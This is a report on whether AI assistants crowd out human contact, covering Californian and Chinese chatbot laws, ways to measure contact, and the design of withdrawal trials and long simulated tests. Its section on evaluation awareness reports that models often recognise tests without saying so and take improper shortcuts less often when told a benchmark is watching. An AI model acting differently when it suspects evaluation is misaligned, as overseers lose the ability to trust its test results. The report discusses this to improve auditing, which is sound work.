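| Who benefits | All users, with extra rules for known minors | Under-18s |
| Notice that it is an AI | For anyone who might be misled, and for known minors | For under-18s, repeated during long conversations |
| Breaks | A reminder every three hours for known minors | One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the limits |
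| Reporting | Yearly, on crisis referrals and suicide protocols, from July 2027 | Risk assessments and independent audits, with public summaries of the audits |
| Dependence | No rule | Reasonable measures to stop the chatbot encouraging emotional reliance |
| Human contact | Referral to crisis services | Referral to crisis services, and no discouraging a child from telling a suitable adult about health or safety concerns |

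SB 1119 targets several of the tactics that Chen and Hiniker's participants described. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, suggesting that a child needs to return often, or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. Adults get these protections only if a company chooses not to determine its users' ages and must therefore apply the children's rules to everyone.

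California may have no required break reminder at all in the first half of 2027. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, including the three-hour reminder. California laws usually take effect on 1 January, but the replacement rules don't start until July.

SB 1119 could also make it harder for an assistant to act as a scaffold. If Martin were 15, the assistant would by default have no memory of earlier conversations and send no push notifications, which would make it harder to reduce its help gradually or ask him how a conversation with someone went. A parent could change those settings. However, the law also requires companies to stop a chatbot from trying to treat a child's mental health unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device. Suggesting one opening line would probably be allowed, but a planned course of exposure for social anxiety might count as treatment.

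Neither law requires a company to find out whether its users see other people. The reports under SB 243 may contain only the listed information about suicide and crisis referrals. An earlier version of the bill would have required regular third-party audits, according to the California State Assembly, but lawmakers removed that requirement. SB 1119 does require audits, with the first due by 2029, but auditors will check compliance with child safety rules. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032, which may leave out many dedicated companion apps.

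A time limit doesn't guarantee human contact either. The two-hour cap applies to each company's chatbots separately, so a child can switch to another company's. A child could also spend the freed time with a tablet or television, as some did in the Qrobot trial.

### China's rules

China has national rules that apply to adults as well. The Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) published a draft for comment in December 2025. Five government bodies issued the final version on 10 April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), and it took effect on 15 July.

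The draft covered services that simulate human personality, thinking and communication and interact emotionally with people. Jiang (2026) reports in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* that the final version covers those that provide "continuous emotional interaction". The added word "continuous" may exclude an assistant that comforts someone once while editing their email. Its effect on an assistant that a user confides in every evening is less clear.

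For minors, the rules go further than California's. Companies may not offer them virtual companions or romantic partners, according to CGTN (2026). The rules also ban verbal abuse and content that encourages self-harm or suicide, as the World Internet Conference (2026) reports.

The draft also included an alert after two hours of continuous use, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026). It appears to have prohibited companies from making the replacement of social contact a design goal, which would be the closest any of these rules comes to addressing human contact. Inclusion in the draft does not establish that either provision is current law. Even if the second provision survived, it would restrict companies' design goals, and a product could displace its users' friends without being designed to do so.

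Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares the Chinese draft with laws in New York and California. Xin argues that American law lets users decide how close they get to an AI and steps in only to prevent extremes such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and considers the effect on their social relationships. SB 1119 has since narrowed that difference for children, but Xin's description still fits the law for most American adults.

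### Regulating changes over months

Shi and colleagues think that laws like SB 243 cover too few products and too short a period. Because people come to confide in general-purpose assistants while using them for other things, they want such laws to cover these assistants explicitly. They also want the laws to address gradual changes in whom people turn to for support, like the shift towards AI in the ChatGPT trial.

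Under the proposal, companies would warn new users that an assistant may change whom they turn to, and notify them when a conversation moves from a task to emotional support. Assistants would sometimes suggest sharing a worry with a friend, relative or professional, and would remember less from emotional conversations. Companies couldn't use these conversations to pursue engagement targets. Major companies would have to publish independent audits of whether heavy use for emotional support is associated with less human interaction or more loneliness.

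One objection is privacy. Software has to check every conversation for signs of emotion to detect when a request for help with an email has become a confession. Anthropic already scans Claude.ai conversations for risk of suicide or self-harm, but emotional support is a much broader category. Measuring changes in human contact would require even more personal information, including whom users see. Companies could limit the intrusion by studying only paid volunteers.

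Cost is a weaker objection for large companies. A study would need about 1,600 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect on loneliness as small as the one in the deactivation experiment. At that experiment's rates, participants' bonuses would total roughly $140,000. The maker of a small companion app might struggle to pay this. An exemption like California's would spare it the expense but could leave some of the riskiest products unstudied.

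The money would be better spent on randomised studies than on the correlations Shi and colleagues propose. Folk and Dunn's surveys suggest that loneliness may lead to chatbot use, so a product that attracts lonely people could look harmful even if it had no effect on them.

The charge of paternalism is stronger against some measures than others. Adults can ignore a warning at the start, but limiting memory takes away something they may value, and regular suggestions to call a friend would be unkind to someone who is housebound and has nobody to call. The evidence for a lasting change in whom people turn to comes mainly from stated preferences in one four-week trial. That may justify warnings and further studies, but it is weak grounds for restricting what adults can choose. If lawmakers require regular prompts or limits on memory, they could let adults turn them off.

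## How to test whether support has faded and human contact has grown

Audits and payments for success both need a way to tell whether an assistant has left its users with more company. Product use is the easiest figure for a developer to collect. Suppose the company behind Martin's assistant reports that its average user sends 60% fewer messages after six months. Successful fading could explain the drop, but use falls for many other reasons. People try a new product heavily and then get bored with it. They also tend to sign up when things are at their worst, so many would need less help a few months later whatever the assistant did. In the Replika trial, most participants had stopped using the chatbot four weeks after the study ended, although it hadn't improved their social health.

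### Use and contact together

Falling use means more when we also know what happened to the user's contact with people:

| Use of the assistant | Human contact | Likely explanation | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Up | Successful fading | A friendly newcomer joined the user's team |
| Down | Down | Abandonment: the user gave up on the assistant and on people | Illness or depression reduced both |
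| Up | Up | Complement | A new job brought more colleagues and more emails to write |
| Up | Down | Substitution | A friend moved away, and the user turned to the assistant afterwards |
| Down here, up elsewhere | Up or down | The user moved to another product | |

The outcome in the last row is easy to miss because the company's own records can't show it. If Martin deletes the assistant and spends three hours a night with another company's companion chatbot, those records look the same as if he had started going out with his colleagues. Researchers therefore have to ask about every AI product a person uses. They should also count personal conversations separately from help with tasks such as spreadsheets.

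The table classifies changes without showing what caused them. It also leaves out people whose contact stays the same, such as a housebound user who talks to the assistant every day and has nobody to visit.

### Measuring human contact

Researchers first have to decide what counts as human contact. Martin's "good morning" counts, but it would be misleading to record it and an hour in the pub as one interaction each. The time spent and the number of people are both worth recording. Phone calls probably belong with meetings in person, while text messages are better counted separately. Unwanted contact, such as an hour with a bullying manager, shouldn't count as a success.

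Loneliness scales are the most familiar measure. In the deactivation experiment, Zhao and colleagues used the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which doesn't measure contact. They also used a version of the Lubben Social Network Scale, which asks how many relatives and friends a person hears from, can confide in and can call on for help. This comes closer to measuring contact, but scores change slowly. Martin could eat lunch with colleagues for a month before he thought of any of them as someone to call on.

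In a time diary, people record what they did the previous day, for how long and with whom, which gives hours of contact directly. But people forget short exchanges, and Helen's four minutes at her colleague's desk could be recorded only as part of an hour marked "work". This matters because an assistant seems most likely to displace this kind of contact, where someone asks a colleague a quick question. A single day may also be unusual, so each person needs to fill in a diary for several days, including a weekend.

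Brief phone surveys rely less on memory. Zhao and colleagues sent participants eleven daily surveys asking how many people they had interacted with and how long they had spent socialising and working. Researchers can also send prompts at random moments asking whether the person is with anyone. Suppose Martin spends 7 of his 112 waking hours a week with people, and his phone prompts him five times a day. In a typical week, he will be with somebody at about 2 of the 35 prompts. If the prompts are independent of each other, the estimate of his weekly hours has a standard error of about 4.6 hours, which is too imprecise to judge Martin individually. When the estimates are averaged over 393 people like him, this source of error shrinks to about 14 minutes.

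People may also ignore a prompt because they are busy talking to someone, which would make them look more isolated than they are. Repeated prompts about whether they are alone may make people feel lonely or lead them to call a friend.

Researchers can check what participants say about themselves against reports from friends or family. A friend who doesn't know whether the participant still has the assistant has less reason to look for an improvement. But participants will probably nominate the people they get on with best, and some of those people see only part of their lives, as a colleague does at work. The most isolated participants may have nobody to nominate, so researchers may have no reports on the people they most want to know about.

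Phones can record calls, messages, location and other phones nearby without asking the user anything, so the records don't depend on memory or on a wish to please the researchers. But two phones at the same canteen table produce the same proximity record whether their owners are chatting or eating in silence. Removing an assistant may also change how much someone carries and uses their phone, which could change the records even if contact didn't change.

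The burden on participants and the cost to privacy differ a good deal (the times are rough estimates):

| Measure | Burden | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness or social network scale | A few minutes every month or so | Low |
| Time diary | 15 to 20 minutes for each day recorded | Moderate, since it names activities and companions |
| Brief phone surveys | Under a minute each, but they interrupt | Low to moderate |
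| Reports from friends or family | About 10 minutes of somebody else's time | High for some people, since the friend may learn about their anxiety |
| Passive phone data | Almost none | Very high, and it includes people who never agreed to take part |

For most trials, a sensible main outcome would be weekly hours spent with people, measured each time through a week of brief surveys and two or three diary days. Loneliness and social anxiety need their own scales. Researchers could collect friends' reports for a smaller group of willing participants, but phone records are hard to justify unless the other measures disagree. Researchers should choose the main outcome before they see any data, because with five measures, one will often look good by chance.

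### The withdrawal test

In a withdrawal test, researchers remove an assistant and measure how its users then interact with other people. Meng and colleagues proposed this name for the method they used with the Qrobot and suggested that later studies add a planned fading phase.

In a version for adults like Martin, everyone could use the assistant for eight weeks. Researchers would then randomly assign each person to keep it, to have its help reduced to nothing over the next four weeks, or to lose it at once. They would measure human contact and social anxiety at the start, at the end of the eight weeks, and three and six months after that. By the three-month measurement, people in the fading group would have been without help for about two months, so they couldn't be relying on a script from the assistant to get through a conversation.

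Both outcomes matter because they may move in opposite directions, as they did with the Qrobot. Martin, for example, might be more anxious in the first weeks after losing the assistant but see more of his colleagues by the spring.

This design can compare ways of ending the help, but it can't show whether anyone should have had the assistant in the first place. For that, the trial needs a fourth group that goes without it from the start. Each pair of groups then answers a different question:

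| Groups compared at six months | Question |
|---|---|
| Gradual fading and immediate removal | Does reducing help slowly make people more likely to keep what they gained? |
| Gradual fading and continued access | Do people lose contact when the help fades, or gain it? |
| Continued access and immediate removal | How does the assistant affect people who have got used to it? |
| Immediate removal and no assistant | Do eight weeks of help have a lasting effect? |
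| Gradual fading and no assistant | Does the whole course leave people with more contact than they would have had? |
| Continued access and no assistant | Does longer use add to human contact or take its place? |

Comparing gradual fading with a no-assistant baseline estimates the objective $J$ described earlier. Without this comparison, a developer could claim that fading gives users an extra hour of human contact a week when it has only undone harm the assistant caused.

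Contact might also be higher only among people who keep the assistant. In that case, the assistant would have worked as a lasting aid rather than a temporary scaffold.

Some people will stop using the assistant during the first eight weeks, perhaps because it made them feel worse. If researchers wait until week eight and randomly assign only the remaining users, the three assistant groups will leave out those who quit, while the no-assistant group will include everyone. Researchers can avoid this by assigning people to all four groups at the start and not telling assistant users until week eight whether they will keep the assistant. They then follow everyone who started, including those who quit, and analyse them in their original groups.

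### What could go wrong in the trial

Zhao and colleagues' experiment shows some of the practical difficulties. Among people in the two-week group who finished the study, 19% used AI when they weren't supposed to. If someone used an assistant other than ChatGPT on their phone, the researchers would have known only if that person admitted it. Over six months, more people would break the rules. The researchers also paid participants $40 a week to stay off AI. At that rate, keeping 524 people off it for six months would cost about $545,000.

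Withdrawing only the help with personal matters, while still helping Martin with his spreadsheets, would be cheaper and closer to what fading is meant to do. He could then take his worries to another assistant, so researchers would need to ask about other assistants at each measurement. Even if he did use one, they should still analyse him in the group they assigned him to. If they excluded everyone who broke the rules, the withdrawal groups might lose their most anxious members, which would make those groups' results look better.

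As in the deactivation experiment, participants would know which group they were in and could guess what the researchers hoped to find. Partly to reduce this problem, Zhao and colleagues had their comparison group give up AI for one day. A withdrawal test could give the continued-access group a one-day break from AI in week nine.

The no-assistant group may be the hardest to recruit. Zhao and colleagues expect experiments that introduce people to AI to become harder as fewer people remain who don't use it. Most volunteers will already have ChatGPT or something similar. Researchers could ask them to stop using it for personal matters, or let them carry on as usual. Letting them carry on is easier, but the study would then compare the new assistant with an ordinary one instead of with none.

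Eight weeks may also be too short for people to become dependent. In the deactivation experiment, people who had had their accounts longer benefited more from stopping. But taking an assistant away from someone who has relied on it for three years is riskier. Meng and colleagues admitted only children who had used the robot for up to three months, partly for this reason. A trial could begin with new users and include long-term users later if the first group coped well. All participants should keep access to help in a crisis, and any who deteriorate should be able to get the assistant back.

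### How many people the trial needs

The number depends mostly on the smallest effect worth detecting. For a standardised difference $d$ between two groups, the approximate number of people per group is

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha}+z_{\beta})^2}{d^2}$$

Here $z_{\alpha}$ is 1.960 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, which limits how often the trial finds a difference that isn't there. The value $z_{\beta}$ is 0.842 for 80% power, meaning that the trial would detect a true difference of size $d$ four times in five. For $d = 0.2$, this gives

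$$n = \frac{2\,(1.960+0.842)^2}{0.2^2} \approx 393$$

If a quarter of participants drop out, researchers have to recruit 393 / 0.75 = 524 per group, or 2,096 for all four. If changes in weekly contact have a standard deviation of six hours, as in the earlier example, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations is 72 minutes a week.

Halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed, because $d$ is squared. To detect a difference of 0.1, as in the deactivation experiment, the trial would need about 1,570 people per group at the end and nearly 8,400 recruits in total.

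These figures may be too low. Zhao and colleagues lost 20% of their participants in a few weeks, so assuming a loss of 25% over eight months is optimistic. If 40% dropped out, each group would need 655 recruits. The calculation also assumes a single comparison. A trial with three main comparisons would need about a third more people, after adjusting for the extra chances of a false positive.

Developers will often want to show that fading did no harm. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't establish this, because a small trial can miss a large loss. Suppose the fading and continued-access groups each finish with 393 people and the same average weekly contact. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would still run from about 50 minutes less contact a week with fading to 50 minutes more. Researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a loss they could accept. If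 their limit were half an hour a week, this trial would be too small to rule out a larger loss.

### Why short tests of the model miss gradual harm

Such a trial takes about eight months from first use to final survey, and the company may have replaced the model twice by then. Developers also need tests they can run on a new model in a few days. Most existing tests of this kind are too short for the purpose.

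In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026), a paper on chatbots and mental health, the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and colleagues explain that many tests score only the last message of a conversation, and newer ones often stop after five turns, whereas harmful spirals can run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. Some harms, including withdrawal from other people, can develop without any single message looking unsafe. The model's behaviour can also change as a conversation gets longer. In a 40-turn test that OpenAI published, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer acceptable replies about suicide and self-harm as the conversation went on, while the October version held steady.

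Averages can hide a failure even in a short conversation. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran three OpenAI models through 14 scripted conversations of ten turns each, and a language model scored every reply. GPT-4o averaged 8.4 out of 10 for recognising a crisis, but it scored 3.6 in the early turns of one conversation, when a minor was disclosing self-harm.

A bigger study, *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to simulate users who respond to what the chatbot writes. The model played 30 kinds of user, each combining one of five psychiatric vulnerabilities with one of six aims, such as getting reassurance that would let the user avoid something or becoming close to the chatbot. Nine chatbots each talked to every kind of user three times, which made 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Concerning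 behaviour tended to build up gradually over the turns.

The chatbots showed the least concerning behaviour with users who wanted reassurance, who are also the users most like Hailey. Perhaps the chatbots handled them well, but ten turns may be too few for reassurance to look like a problem. Telling someone that an email sounds friendly is harmless once, but a grader could see the harm of doing it repeatedly only by knowing that this was the fortieth email that month.

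Clinicians' tests face the same limit. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* describes 300 role-plays by Mpathic, a company that AI developers pay for advice. Fifty clinicians designed the role-plays, which each lasted 10 to 15 turns. Mpathic's co-founder said that chatbots' advice tends to get worse in longer conversations, so these role-plays may overstate how well the models perform.

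### A simulated three months

A test of whether support has faded has to cover many conversations with the same user. Testers could simulate a user, Martin, who talks to the assistant three times a week for twelve weeks. A program tracks how frightened he is and what he can do alone, and determines what happens when he tries to speak to a colleague. The assistant sees only what he types. At the end, testers compare the help the assistant gave with the help he needed.

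Evaluators should score the whole sequence of support levels, because an average can hide whether support has faded. Suppose that, on the five-level scale from the earlier fading rule, one assistant gives Martin help at levels 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 over five fortnights, and another gives 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Both average 2, but if Martin is steadily improving, the first has faded its help and the second has made him more dependent on it. Other useful measures are how many weeks pass before the assistant first suggests a particular person, and whether it repeats the suggestion after Martin has asked it to stop.

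The test needs several kinds of simulated user, because an assistant that withdrew from everyone would do well with Martin but badly with others. The assistant should still check the dyslexic manager's spelling in week twelve. It shouldn't advise someone with a controlling partner to talk things over at home, or suggest evening classes to a housebound user every night. One user should lie about having spoken to people, and another should be a sociable adult who likes chatting to an AI and wants no coaching. Models give different answers to the same message, so testers have to run each user many times.

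Simulated users may not behave like real ones. A language model playing an anxious man may explain his feelings more clearly than Martin would, or follow advice too readily. The simulated users in Weilnhammer and colleagues' study were trying to provoke failures, which helps find weaknesses but can't show how common they are. Simulated colleagues may also be kinder than real ones, which would make pushy assistants look better. Morrin recommends checking short tests against longer, more realistic conversations, including real transcripts that people have agreed to donate.

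Developers can avoid simulated users by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues cut off ChatGPT conversations after a message from the user and had a new model write the next reply. For types of bad behaviour whose frequency changed substantially, they correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a test made of difficult prompts. Their worst estimate was wrong by a factor of 21. The method also covers only one reply at a time. It could show that a new model is less likely to suggest turning to other people, but it can't show whether help fades over three months, because the user never responds to the new model's reply.

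### When the grader is wrong

People can't read millions of simulated messages, so another model usually grades them. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that graders built on two different models agreed closely (a correlation of 0.9), and that their grader almost always distinguished high-risk conversations from low-risk ones. But both models could miss the same problems, and deciding whether Martin still needs a role-play in week seven is harder than sorting those high-risk and low-risk conversations, which were clear-cut.

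Tone can also sway graders, as "but you know best" did. Keeman and Keeman cite an experiment in which surface features, especially apologetic wording, shifted models' safety preferences by up to 98%.

Even an accurate grader can produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 2% of conversations discourage human contact, and the grader catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It will flag 6.7% of all conversations, but only about a quarter of those will be real failures. Human reviewers need to check a random sample of both flagged and unflagged conversations to estimate the true rate.

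### When the model suspects a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one of its pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Testers can't rely on a model to mention its suspicions. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites results in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

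It is less clear how much such suspicion changes behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which it describes as very tentative. When Claude Fable 5.2 was told that its task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave, the share of attempts in which it took an improper shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured did make a difference, and a wrong description pushed its performance in the opposite direction. The two results may be compatible, since what peralice told the model also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

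Hsu and Arnesen also found that all six of their models did worse in tests than in comparable real use, so suspecting a test doesn't always make a model look better. It is unknown whether it makes Mythos 5.2 look better or worse. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic linked the model's awareness of a test to a choice it made in 43% of audit transcripts, but gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed.

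Most of this evidence concerns agents doing technical tasks, and conversations about loneliness may be different. But the purpose of a test in which a user types "you're all I need" is easy to guess. A better test would place the important moment in a routine exchange, such as a third request to check the same email. Replayed conversations also help, because Williams and colleagues found that models suspected a test about as rarely in replays as in real use.

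*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating a model's bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test deserves less weight, because the model may be behaving the way it thinks testers want.

### What an outside auditor would need to see

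OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three kinds of evidence: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and auditors' attempts to provoke failures. An auditor checking a claim about human contact would also need evidence of what happened to users afterwards.

For a withdrawal test, the auditor should see the plan the researchers registered before the test began, how many people started and left in each group, and the results for everyone who started, including how many ended up with less human contact. The auditor also needs a list of every change to the product during the trial, including changes to notifications and memory, and a description of what the company rewarded in training.

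For tests of the model, the auditor needs the simulated users' instructions, the grader's instructions and a random sample of conversations, because a company could easily pick only favorable ones. It would help if developers stated their predictions in advance. Williams and colleagues fixed their method for GPT-5.4 before inspecting the results from real use. A developer could publish how often it expects a new model to reduce its help, then report how often it did.

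Auditors can do some of this testing without a company's private data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The results predicted, to within a factor of about three on average, how often recent OpenAI models misbehaved in real use, across categories that included emotional reliance. Estimates this rough could expose a large problem, but about two-thirds of the conversations contained no more than two messages from the user, so auditors can't use them to see how an assistant behaves after weeks of use by the same person.

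To test whether support has faded and human contact has grown, auditors need long records from people who have agreed to share them, ideally with their own reports of human contact. Morrin proposes linking donated transcripts to health records, with strict controls on access. Martin's transcripts would also describe his colleagues, so auditors should read them in a secure system and publish only totals.

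Different kinds of evidence would justify different claims:

| Evidence | What a company could claim | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Falling use | People use this product less | Whether they see more people or have moved to another product |
| Replayed conversations | The new model's next reply suggests other people more often | What it does over several weeks |
| Simulated months | The model can reduce its help as a simulated user improves | Whether real users improve |
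| Users' reports before and after | Users see more people than they did | Whether the assistant is the reason |
| Withdrawal test without a no-assistant group | Fading leaves users with more contact than continued access or sudden removal | Whether they would have done better without the assistant |
| Withdrawal test with a no-assistant group | The assistant gives people like the participants more contact, which lasts after the help ends | Whether this holds for other people and later versions |

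The company may have changed the model by the time a trial's results arrive, so even the best trial may not apply to the current version. The company could run the simulated months and replays on both versions and keep the claim if the two versions behave alike. If the new version remembers more, sends more notifications or has a different training objective, the company should run another trial before repeating the claim.
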